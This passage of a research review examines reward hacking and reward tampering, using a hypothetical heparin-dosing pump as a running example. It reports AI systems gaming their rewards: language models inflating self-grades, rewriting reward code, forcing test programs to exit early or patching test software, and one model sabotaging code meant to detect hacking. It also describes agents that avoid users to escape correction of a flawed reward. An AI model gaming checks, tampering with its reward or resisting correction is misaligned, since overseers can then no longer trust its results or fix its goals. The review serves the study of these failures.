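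Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) extend the term "reward hacking" in another way in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, applying it to a hypothetical attack on software that schedules operating rooms. An insider corrupts the software's training with false feedback, so it learns to favour particular providers. They estimate that a hospital might take three to six months to notice, but they base this on expert judgement, not on a real incident.

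In this scenario a person has corrupted the reward, and the software is learning from it in the ordinary way, without exploiting anything. Everitt and colleagues use "tampering" to mean influence by the agent itself, so a technician who fed false aPTT results to a heparin pump would be poisoning its data. Neither better reward design nor tighter limits on the pump would restrict that technician's access.

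## Why does optimising a proxy defeat the goal?

A drug trial from the late 1980s showed how badly treatment can go wrong when doctors judge it by a proxy. After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with many extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress these beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether this saved lives. Investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned only the patients whose extra beats the drugs suppressed to receive a drug or a placebo.

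Two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, raised the death rate, and the investigators stopped using them early. Their 1991 report in the *New England Journal of Medicine* covers 1,498 patients, followed for ten months on average. Of the 755 who received either drug, 63 died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from disturbed heart rhythm, but 43 patients on the drugs died that way, compared with 16 on placebo.

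Doctors call a proxy like the count of extra heartbeats a *surrogate endpoint*. The drugs had already worked by that measure in everyone who entered the comparison.

Braganza (2022) explains in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* why substitutes like this are hard to avoid. People choosing between options need a single scale to rank them on, and they often have to choose before the long-term results are in. A day's recording is enough to count extra beats, while counting deaths took the trial hundreds of patients and many months. Braganza builds on Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. He is mostly concerned with people and organisations that compete on a measure, such as hospitals judged by patient numbers. But in the arrhythmia trial, choosing a treatment by its effect on the surrogate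 was enough to cause harm, even though nobody was exploiting a loophole.

### A good predictor can be a bad target

Some proxies are wrong from the start. If a programmer put a minus sign in front of the heparin reward by mistake, the pump would get the most reward by keeping patients outside the therapeutic range. Anyone who compared the scores with patients' results in existing records would see the error.

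The count of extra heartbeats was harder to fault, because it predicted death in untreated patients. But a low count was not a good sign when a drug had caused it, probably because the same drugs made damaged hearts more prone to lethal rhythms. Nobody could have learned this from records of untreated patients, because no drug had lowered their counts.

A proxy of this kind can pass every check on ordinary data and still fail once someone acts on it. This matters more for a learning system than for a doctor choosing between two drugs, because training searches a huge number of possible policies for ones that raise the proxy, and many of those policies include actions that never appear in the records.

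### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the problem its first formal definition. They compare policies by their *return*, the total reward a policy earns on average, which they write as J. A proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

Some change of policy raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. For example, over 48 hours the pulsing heparin pump passes all eight tests, while a steady infusion fails the first test before settling. The pulsing pump scores higher but keeps the patient in range for far less of the time.

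Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to its owner. If the owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on what the owner wants. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the owner would prefer the latter. Both proxies simplify the goal by leaving out rooms, and it takes some work to see that only the first is safe.

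Their main theorem covers the set of all policies, including those that choose actions partly at random. On that set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies in exactly the same order as the true reward, or if one of the two reward functions is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. A designer who could write a proxy with the same ranking would already have written something equivalent to the true reward for the purpose of choosing policies.

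The result is so demanding because a policy's return is a weighted sum, in which the reward for each action in each situation counts in proportion to how often the policy takes that action there. We can picture the policies as points on a map, with one set of straight, evenly spaced contour lines for the proxy and another for the true reward. Unless the two sets of lines are parallel, some direction on the map raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Policies that mix their actions in slightly different proportions fill the map without gaps, so there is always a policy in that direction.

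A good training algorithm would ignore policies that do poorly on the proxy, but Skalse and colleagues prove that optimising the proxy can still work against the goal among the policies that remain. These policies fill a region of the space of possible policies, and even a small region allows changes that raise the proxy score while worsening performance on the real goal.

The exception is a finite list of policies, which may not include any policy that scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. For any finite list with at least two policies that behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a useful, unhackable proxy that doesn't simply reproduce the true ranking. A pump that could choose only among five constant infusion rates might be safe under a crude aPTT reward because none of its options is a pulse. But the proof shows only that such a proxy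 exists, and the designer's own proxy may not qualify.

The theorem doesn't estimate how likely hacking is or how much harm it would do. It treats a trivial difference between two policies the same as one that decides whether a patient lives. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts cases where a policy scores badly on the proxy and well on the goal. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that such cases are unlikely to matter in practice, since an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change by accident. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring small differences, or weighting each pair of policies by how likely training is to encounter it.

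They recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before anyone deploys it.

### A controller that saves on insulin

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) tried to define reward hacking in a way that captures the cases people worry about. They start from a *base policy*, a familiar way of behaving such as current practice. A reward function counts as a reasonable proxy if it is positively correlated with the true reward across the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did.

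The first condition rules out the heparin reward with the stray minus sign, which was never a reasonable proxy. The second sets a threshold, so a mediocre result doesn't automatically count as hacking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and describes it as less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' test cases, a program controls insulin for a virtual patient with type 1 diabetes, in a simulator based on one that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which used the same simulator earlier, describes how the program works. Every five minutes, it receives a noisy glucose reading and sets the dose, using the last four hours of readings and doses. In Laidlaw and colleagues' version, the true reward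 is a standard measure of the patient's health risk, while the proxy prioritises the cost of insulin. The base policy imitates a conventional feedback controller.

The proxy and the true reward were correlated under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues trained new policies on the proxy, some freely and others with a penalty for departing from the base policy. The table shows the true reward, in thousands, as the median of five training runs. The scores are negative because they measure risk, so closer to zero is better.

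| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −599.0 |
| Proxy, with a KL penalty on actions | −73.4 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on actions | −74.8 |
| Proxy, with a KL penalty on situations and actions | −48.9 |
| Proxy, with a χ² penalty on situations and actions | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone made the risk score about eight times worse than the base policy's, and the five runs hardly differed. The glucose sensor and the scoring both worked correctly. The program had learned to choose the cheapest treatment, which would not keep the patient alive.

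### Staying close to familiar behaviour

KL divergence and χ² divergence both measure how far one set of probabilities has moved from another, but χ² penalises rare behaviour much more steeply. In this simulator, however, what the penalty was applied to mattered more than which formula it used.

A penalty on actions compares the doses that the trained policy and the base policy would give in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues show a policy that incurs only a small penalty of this kind, because at any moment it gives only slightly less insulin than the base policy. But the small cuts accumulate, and the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. The other penalty also compares how often each policy reaches each situation, so it increases when the trained policy leads to abnormal glucose more often than the base policy does. With that penalty, training on the flawed proxy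 achieved most of the improvement that training on the true reward would have produced.

They also prove a guarantee. If r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² measures how much the situations and actions of the new policy differ from those of the base policy, and each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 1. The term after the minus sign is then 0.6, so the policy is certain to have improved on the true reward if its proxy reward has risen by more than 0.6 standard deviations. Unless the correlation is perfect, we have to discount more of the policy's apparent gain the further it moves from the base policy's behaviour.

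These results probably make the method look somewhat better than it is. Laidlaw and colleagues tuned the training settings so that hacking would occur without a penalty, which makes sense for testing a remedy but gives little evidence of how often it would occur otherwise. The table also shows each penalty at its best strength, which they chose using the true reward. A real designer couldn't do that. They tried seven strengths for the most successful penalty, and only three beat the base policy. The weakest scored −164.0 and the strongest −113.3, both worse than the base policy. Their theory gives a formula for the right strength, but the formula depends on r, which also depends on the true reward.

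For heparin, the base policy would be ordinary hospital dosing. Hospital records contain almost no large doses shortly before a scheduled test, so a penalty on situations and actions would strongly discourage the pulsing strategy, provided the record of each situation included the time until the next test. Lim and colleagues' limit on each heparin dose was of the weaker kind, and might not prevent a slow drift in which each dose was plausible on its own.

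This safeguard keeps the new policy close to ordinary practice, so if that practice is poor, the safeguard preserves it. The guarantee also holds only if the new policy never does anything the base policy never does, so it cannot cover a better treatment that nobody has tried.

### How far can you push a proxy?

Researchers have studied the same question in more detail in chatbot training. Developers first train a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) examined how far this can go before the answers get worse. Asking people to judge every stage would have cost too much, so the researchers replaced the human judges with one large reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers.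 Smaller reward models trained on most of these labels served as the proxies.

They optimised against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which means generating n answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept going up. Two simple formulas fit the results:

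best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score, and d is the distance from the original chatbot, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. α describes how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β describes how quickly the gain wears away. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then tested whether it predicted the results for samples of up to 60,000.

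Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. Picking the highest-scoring answers then selects partly for luck, and on average only half of the apparent gain is real, but the true reward still rises with the proxy. Gao and colleagues point out that the true reward falls only if the noise is unusual or something else is happening, such as the proxy scoring some kinds of answer wrongly. The arrhythmia drugs failed in this more serious way. If the extra beats had merely been a noisy guide, the drugs would have saved fewer lives than expected instead of causing deaths.

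Larger reward models and more data both delayed the decline. Below about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model was barely better than guessing.

Later work has mostly supported the shape of the curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train a chatbot directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4 as the judge, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. The decline therefore doesn't require a separate reward model.

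Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the setup with newer models and asked how the safe distance depends on the amount of data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion, and their largest dataset contained 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designer allows. The formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. It implies that K should grow only with the logarithm of the data. Once K exceeds that amount, further optimisation has no more information to draw on and may do harm. Data also buys improvement very slowly. Ignoring the constants, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about a quarter.

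Gao and colleagues also tested the usual precaution, a KL penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point. In their experiments, the penalty had about the same effect as stopping training early. It did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting point, although they warned that this might depend on their settings.

Laidlaw and colleagues later found a small benefit from penalties in a chatbot experiment. The base policy scored 16.37, training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, and training with the best KL and χ² penalties raised it to 16.81 and 16.94. In one of the five KL runs, however, a separate AI judge preferred the trained chatbot's answers to the base policy's only 12% of the time, so even the best setting didn't reliably prevent hacking.

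All of these experiments measure the goal with another model, which is also a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues left out a comparison with training on the "true" reward in their chatbot experiment because a chatbot could hack that reward too with enough optimisation.

### Do more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more?

Pan and colleagues made the best-known early case that more capable agents exploit flawed rewards more. They deliberately wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game *Riverraid*. They trained agents of different sizes on each reward, with the largest networks having 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine cases, training on the flawed reward lowered the true reward, and in four of those five, the drop came suddenly as the networks grew.

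One of the sudden drops occurred on a simulated motorway with a slip road. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge their cars smoothly into the traffic. Larger networks stopped the cars on the slip road and left them there, which let the more numerous cars on the motorway keep moving. Average speed rose, but the passengers on the slip road never arrived, and tests on the small networks alone would not have revealed the problem.

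The insulin result needs more careful interpretation because Pan and colleagues assigned the proxy and true rewards the opposite way round from Laidlaw and colleagues. Their proxy was the patient's health risk, and their true reward was the cost of treatment, including emergency visits, for a patient who couldn't afford the safest plan. Larger networks reduced the risk of dangerously low glucose but used so much more insulin that the treatment cost more overall. Most doctors would consider that good but expensive treatment. A simulator can measure both quantities, but someone still has to decide which one is the goal.

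Size made no such difference when Gao and colleagues compared chatbots with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger one gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly identical. The newer *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports the opposite pattern on one measure, with smaller models relying more on simple features such as answer length.

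The disagreement may arise because some flaws are harder to find than others. An agent needs some skill to discover that it can benefit from blocking a slip road, so a weak agent never does, whereas any chatbot can write longer answers. If this is right, capability matters most when the loophole is hard to find.

Timed heparin pulses are probably of the harder kind. Pan and colleagues varied the agents' control and information as well as the size of their networks. In the traffic task, finer control over actions lowered the true reward but left the proxy reward about the same. In the pandemic task, better information about infections had a slight effect of the same sort. The heparin algorithm of Nemati and colleagues had neither minute-by-minute control nor access to the testing schedule. Adding both would be a sensible upgrade, but it would also give the algorithm what it needs to time a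 pulse.

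## When would a learning system tamper with its own reward?

If a hospital mistakenly gave a heparin pump write access to the laboratory record, would the pump change the test results to earn more reward?

Theorists have mostly concluded that a learning system would tamper with its own reward if it predicts the results of its actions and picks whichever one leads to the most observed reward. The experiments are harder to interpret, partly because many trained systems do not choose their actions that way.

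### Why controlling the signal can pay

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes a hypothetical "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world. Every observation passes through the box, which the agent can program. The agent's observations include its reward, so it can set the box to show the maximum reward of 1 at every step, whatever is happening outside.

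The agent may not be sure that its world contains such a box. Let P be the probability it gives to the box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P. Leaving it alone is worth at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), which generously assumes perfect reward in any world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

If the pump's rewards ranged from 0 to 1 and honest dosing earned 0.5 on average, the pump would edit the record once it estimated the probability that editing worked at more than two-thirds. If honest dosing earned 0.9, that estimate would have to reach 91%. The pump might well edit the record at a lower estimate, because the calculation makes honest dosing look better than it is.

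A controller that already does well has less to gain from tampering. Africa and Ting prove a related result for an agent that knows tampering works. If tampering always earns the full reward of 1 and an honest action earns at most r on average, tampering is worth at least 1 − r more than any honest action, however far ahead the agent plans. This advantage can disappear if honest work also earns the maximum. The pulsing pump scores +1 at every test, so editing the record would add nothing to its reward. If the reward also included a penalty for using heparin, the pump could score higher by giving none and faking every test result.

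Ring and Orseau asked whether other kinds of agent would avoid the box. An agent with a goal defined by its observations would use it, and so would one rewarded for predicting its observations, since the box can make them perfectly predictable. Only an agent that seeks new knowledge would not keep using it, because the box reveals nothing about the world outside. This is little help with dosing, because a controller should not seek out surprising blood results. Ring and Orseau also argue that, under certain conditions, a reward maximiser with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, because only a change to that code could interrupt its reward. These agents are idealised planners that no real computer could run, and the paper's claims are more often "statements" supported by arguments than theorems with proofs.

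Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program will try to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one will alter its sensors so that they always report a win. They compare this program with a "utility agent", which values the state of the board directly:

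reward agent: maximise the sum of P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r

utility agent: maximise the sum of P(s | a) × u(s)

Here a is the action, s the resulting state, r the observed reward and u(s) the value of the state. The second formula does not contain r, so a false reward cannot increase its value. But designers have to write u in terms of the agent's internal model of the world, which may be impossible to interpret in a neural network. For the pump, u would have to score the patient's blood instead of the test result, and the designers chose a proxy because they could not score the blood directly.

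Everitt and Hutter's compromise is an agent that treats the reward as evidence about u. They show that this agent still values every action exactly as an ordinary reward agent does. They therefore allow it to take an action only if the rewards it expects to see afterwards are as likely as its beliefs about u imply. A pump that edits its record is certain to see +1. If its beliefs about what clinicians value give an under-treated patient only a small chance of deserving +1, this constraint rules out the edit without anyone having to prohibit record editing explicitly. The proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. How to give an agent suitable beliefs remains an open question.

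Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that must learn what its goal is. When people send it a large reward to show that something pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what pleased them, and no observation can refute this. During the pump's training, the recorded number would always have matched the blood, so the pump's experience would fit "keep the blood in range" and "keep the recorded number in range" equally well. The two goals would differ only if the record were false, and the reward would then depend on the record.

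According to the published abstract, the argument rests on "a few assumptions" and concerns an advanced agent planning in an unknown environment. In *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, an article for The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter argue that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this type would probably be incompatible with human survival. A heparin pump is far less capable than such an agent, but its training data would contain the same ambiguity.

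### What a causal diagram can rule out

Everitt and colleagues developed a way to look for these incentives without knowing how clever the agent is. They draw the decision problem as a *causal influence diagram*, with squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for its rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one thing may directly affect another. A dotted arrow leading to a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

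In their terms, an agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it is able to cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. On the diagram, the event must therefore lie on a path of arrows that leads from a decision to a reward. The honest path for the pump is

dose → blood → test result → reward

Write access to the laboratory system adds another:

edit → stored result → reward

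If the hospital makes the record read-only, the second path is no longer available, so editing the record can't be an instrumental goal, even for much more capable software.

Everitt and colleagues state that a diagram can establish that an instrumental goal is absent, but never that one is present. An arrow means that one thing *may* depend on another, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible. The reward function might ignore the variable in question, or tampering might yield less reward than doing the task as intended. A finding of absence is also reliable only if the diagram is accurate. An engineer who forgot that the pump can flush the sampling line would leave out an arrow and approve an unsafe design.

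If every path from a variable to the reward passes through an agent's later decisions, the agent's only reason to influence that variable is to get better information. This is true of a pump that requests an extra blood test to help choose the next dose, as long as the result doesn't also count towards its reward. If the result does count, there is a direct path from the test to the reward, and the pump may gain by timing the test to get a favourable result.

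### Judging plans by the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues examine a remedy that they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's 2007 work on programs able to rewrite their own code. An ordinary agent predicts the rewards it will observe, including any that come from an altered reward function. The remedy is to score every predicted future with the function the agent has now:

ordinary agent: R(S₁; Θ₁) + R(S₂; Θ₂) + …

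current-reward-function agent: R(S₁; Θ₀) + R(S₂; Θ₀) + …

S₁ and S₂ are future states, Θ₀ is the present setting of the reward function, and Θ₁ and Θ₂ are its settings later on.

If the pump can lower its own limit from 60 seconds to 30, an ordinary agent expects that making this change would earn it a reward of +0.99 at each test for leaving a patient at 35 seconds. A current-reward-function agent scores the same future with today's limit and gets −1, so it has no reason to make the change.

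When the reward function changes, the agent's later decisions will follow the new version, so an agent that takes this into account can gain by preventing the change. Suppose doctors want to lower the pump's target for a patient who has started to bleed. Judged by the pump's present limits, the outcome is better if the update never arrives. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a version of their rocks-and-diamonds world in which the agent starts with a function that wrongly rewards rocks, and a user will correct it if the agent walks past. The best plan for an agent that anticipates the correction is to avoid the user and keep collecting rocks.

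An alternative agent plans as though its current reward function will govern all its later decisions, even though that function may change. It therefore gains nothing by causing or preventing an update. In the same world, it does not avoid the user, receives the correction and collects diamonds. This agent seems better suited to a hospital, where staff must be able to change a target. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. They also suggest that some common learning algorithms may already tend to produce one kind of agent or the other, so a design team could build a pump that resists updates without intending to.

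The guarantee depends on assumptions that could easily fail on a ward. One is that the reward function's settings do not directly affect the world. If nurses read the target range off the pump's screen and use it when they dose by hand, changing that range changes the patient's treatment, so the pump may have an incentive to change it.

The remedy also does not prevent input tampering, because today's limits would still score a falsified reading of 80 seconds as +1. To address this, Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. A pump that had changed a result from 45 to 80 would still estimate the patient's aPTT at about 45, so its reward would not rise. The reward function would have to interpret those beliefs correctly, and the pump would have to receive unaltered observations often enough to keep them accurate. The hourly drug-level estimates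 in He and Mintz's heparin model are a simple example of beliefs that people can read.

For the pump that talks a clinician into relaxing the limits, designers could instead base the score on the limits the clinician *would* have set if the pump had followed some fixed, harmless policy. Persuading the clinician would then not raise the pump's score. But the pump might also ignore a real correction that the clinician made only in response to the pump's actual behavior.

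None of these methods addresses reward gaming, and Everitt and colleagues say that writing a good reward function remains a problem. A pump rewarded only on accurate test results could evaluate every plan with its current reward function and still pulse before each test.

### Does a trained system pursue its reward?

The agent discussed so far aims at its observed reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that training need not produce such an agent. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so the trained system may have a collection of useful habits without aiming to get reward.

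Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. The heparin pump would meet this definition if it reliably chose to falsify a +1 over treating a patient well when the results would never reach the scoring system. Learning to pulse before tests would not show this, since trial and error could strengthen late doses simply because good scores followed them. If the pump never edited a record during training, no reward would have strengthened record editing. On this view, a pump with access to the record would tamper with it only if it had happened upon record editing while still learning, or if it extended something else it had learned.

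Critics reply that training selects for high scores. Once a system understands its situation, doing whatever it expects to be rewarded for will score higher than doing the task whenever the two differ, so training should gradually favour pursuing reward. This argument requires that the two differ during training, which is fairly likely when the reward is based on something as crude as four blood tests a day, and that the system tries the more rewarding behaviour at least once.

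In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the claim to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly instead of planning with a model of the world. Ring and Orseau's agents do plan with a model, so the two arguments are largely about different systems.

Whether learning continues after deployment also matters. *Two notions of a goal*, a reply to Turner, points out that an agent with a training cut-off no longer learns once it is in use, while a continual learner keeps learning as it acts. Challen and colleagues imagined a pump that keeps learning. If it happened to alter a record on the ward and a good score followed, the next update would make another alteration more likely, whether or not the pump had any representation of reward.

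The objection is also weaker for language models. They are pretrained on a great deal of text about reward and reward hacking, so reinforcement learning can strengthen reasoning about reward that is already there. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than he thought in 2022, though he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

### A reset button in a grid world

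The theory assumes that an agent tampers because tampering increases its reward. Metoyer (2026), in the preprint *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found that in a set of small grid worlds, an easy way to tamper can ruin learning even when doing the task yields more reward.

The reward was *homeostatic*, meaning that the agent was rewarded for relieving its internal needs. A medical controller might be rewarded in a similar way for bringing a patient's physiological value back towards its target. The agent had three needs: exploring, picking things up and opening doors. Each ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. Metoyer added their squares into a single "drive", then rewarded the agent whenever the drive fell and penalised it whenever the drive rose.

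This limits what the agent can collect. If the drive is D₀ at the start and D_T at the end, the payments add up to

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_T−1 − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and cannot fall below zero, so no agent can earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one episode. Metoyer proves that the cap also holds when later rewards count for less. People have proposed bounded rewards like this as a safer target, on the reasoning that gaming them can earn only so much.

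Nemati and colleagues' heparin reward has no cap on its total. It gives up to +1 for every reading in range, so a pump that faked its readings could keep accumulating reward for as long as it stayed connected.

In the main task, DoorKey, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal quickly gave a reward of almost 1, in addition to any reward from the agent's needs. Metoyer turned an unused action into a reset button that set all three needs to zero. Agents trained with PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, solved the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In KeyCorridor, another grid task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it.

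Solving the task would still have earned the agents more reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of each task and, in every layout, found a route to the goal that earned more than 0.75. In DoorKey, pressing the button once or twice and then walking to the goal earned at least 1.46 after discounting. The trained agents earned about 0.7, nearly all of it from relieving their needs.

The agents had probably not learned to tamper, since their choices remained close to random. In two of the four DoorKey settings, they pressed the button less often than an agent choosing at random would. They usually picked up the key but seldom opened the door. Metoyer reports that PPO failed to learn the task, that its policy stayed diffuse, and that its rate of pressing adjusted to how fast the needs grew.

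Charging for each press repaired the damage. The table shows one DoorKey setting, with 20 runs at each price.

| Cost per press | Runs that solved the task | Share of steps spent pressing (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 4.3% |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| No reset button | 20 of 20 | – |

Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep pressing at a penalty of 0.1 and that only about 3 of 20 would solve the task. In a smaller grid, where the best policy could be calculated exactly, pressing stopped being optimal at a penalty of about 0.011. The threshold for these learners is between 0.01 and 0.1, and Metoyer tested no values in between.

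Agents rewarded only for reaching the goal solved 11 of 20 runs in this setting. The needs reward therefore helped agents a great deal when they could not tamper with it, but was worse than no extra reward when they could.

Metoyer suggests an explanation but did not test it. An agent pressing buttons at random already keeps its needs low and collects most of the 0.75. Each press is rewarded immediately, while the reward for reaching the goal is rare at first, so the frequent small rewards may outweigh it. The training logs are at least consistent with this. Nearly every run reached the goal by chance early on, but 77 of those runs later failed, and only 7 of the 77 had partly learned the route before losing it.

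Some agents without the button gamed the reward instead by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up. In DoorKey, more agents did this when their needs grew faster, up to 18 of 20 at one of the faster rates. This didn't benefit them either, because their other two needs went unmet. In KeyCorridor, almost all the agents had stopped by the end of training, and the one that still repeatedly picked up the key solved the task anyway.

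The experiments used two small grid worlds and essentially one configuration of one algorithm. Metoyer wrote down predictions before each of the four main rounds and reports that 9 of 23 hypotheses failed, which makes the main result easier to trust, but the explanation for it is still a guess. The finding suggests that incentive analysis may not be enough for designers of medical systems, because showing that tampering is not the best strategy does not show that a learner will find the better one.

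### Language models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting gave two language models even more direct control over their reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews as positive or negative, do single-digit arithmetic, and summarise news articles in one sentence. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

Each task had three conditions. In the *control* condition, the reward was the external score. In the *honest* condition, the model also graded its own answer, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the *selfgrade* condition, the grade was the reward. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. The honest and selfgrade conditions used the same prompts, so any difference between them should come from using the grade as the reward.

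On summarisation, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 in the selfgrade condition while its accuracy was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 in the control condition. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy, and for summaries it reached about 0.92. But it was already about 0.55 in the honest condition, where a high grade did not increase the reward. More than half of the inflation may therefore come from ordinary overconfidence, or from ROUGE scoring one-sentence summaries harshly.

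Inflation was much smaller where answers were clearly right or wrong. In the selfgrade condition, it was about 0.20 for film reviews. In the honest condition, it was near zero or negative for both reviews and arithmetic. A model could also inflate its grades while still doing the task. Mistral, for example, got about 75% of the arithmetic right.

Africa and Ting do not say how many times they repeated each run, and both models are small by current standards. They also gave the models control of the reward, so the experiment cannot show that a model would seek that control. Turner's account explains the result well. Training strengthened the models' tendency to write high numbers, and neither model needed to want reward or know that its grade was a reward.

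The simplest remedy is to keep a system's assessment of its own work out of its reward, as in the honest condition. Africa and Ting caution that this may not be enough for a more capable model, which could inflate its grades to influence later decisions about its deployment.

### Does gaming lead to tampering?

A system that learns to game its reward in small ways might also tamper with it when given the chance. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, using language models from the AI company Anthropic that are now several generations old. They trained the models on a series of increasingly serious exploits, starting with agreeing with a user's political views and later including altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the models a task they had never practised, in which they could edit a copy of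 the code that calculated their reward.

Models that had completed the whole series rewrote the reward code in fewer than 0.2% of about 33,000 trials. A comparison model that had skipped the series never did so in 100,000 trials. Gaming therefore generalised to tampering, but very rarely, even though the researchers had designed the series to encourage it. Retraining the models to stop the early exploits made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

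McKee-Reid and colleagues (2024) followed this up with OpenAI models in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. They found that letting the models reflect on failed attempts and try again could lead to gaming without any training on the series. After training on the resulting high-scoring answers, GPT-4o-mini edited its own reward function in very rare cases.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) used more realistic training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a model how to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used for its real models and knew to be exploitable. The model learned to cheat, for example by making the program exit with a success code before the tests could fail, or by altering the testing software so that it reported every test as passed.

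The second trick is already input tampering in Everitt and colleagues' terms, because it falsifies the results the reward depends on. The study therefore provides less evidence about the step from gaming to tampering than about what happens once a system has learned to tamper. When the researchers asked the model to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases, although nobody had trained it to do that. Standard safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted more independently.

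When the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting, it cheated just as much, but misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. This suggests that the wider misbehaviour came largely from what the model had learned to associate with cheating, and less from the reward it had collected. A controller trained only on doses and blood results would have no such associations. If it tampered with its reward, the more likely reason would be that an earlier edit had been followed by a good score.

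## Has reward gaming appeared in research on automated treatment?

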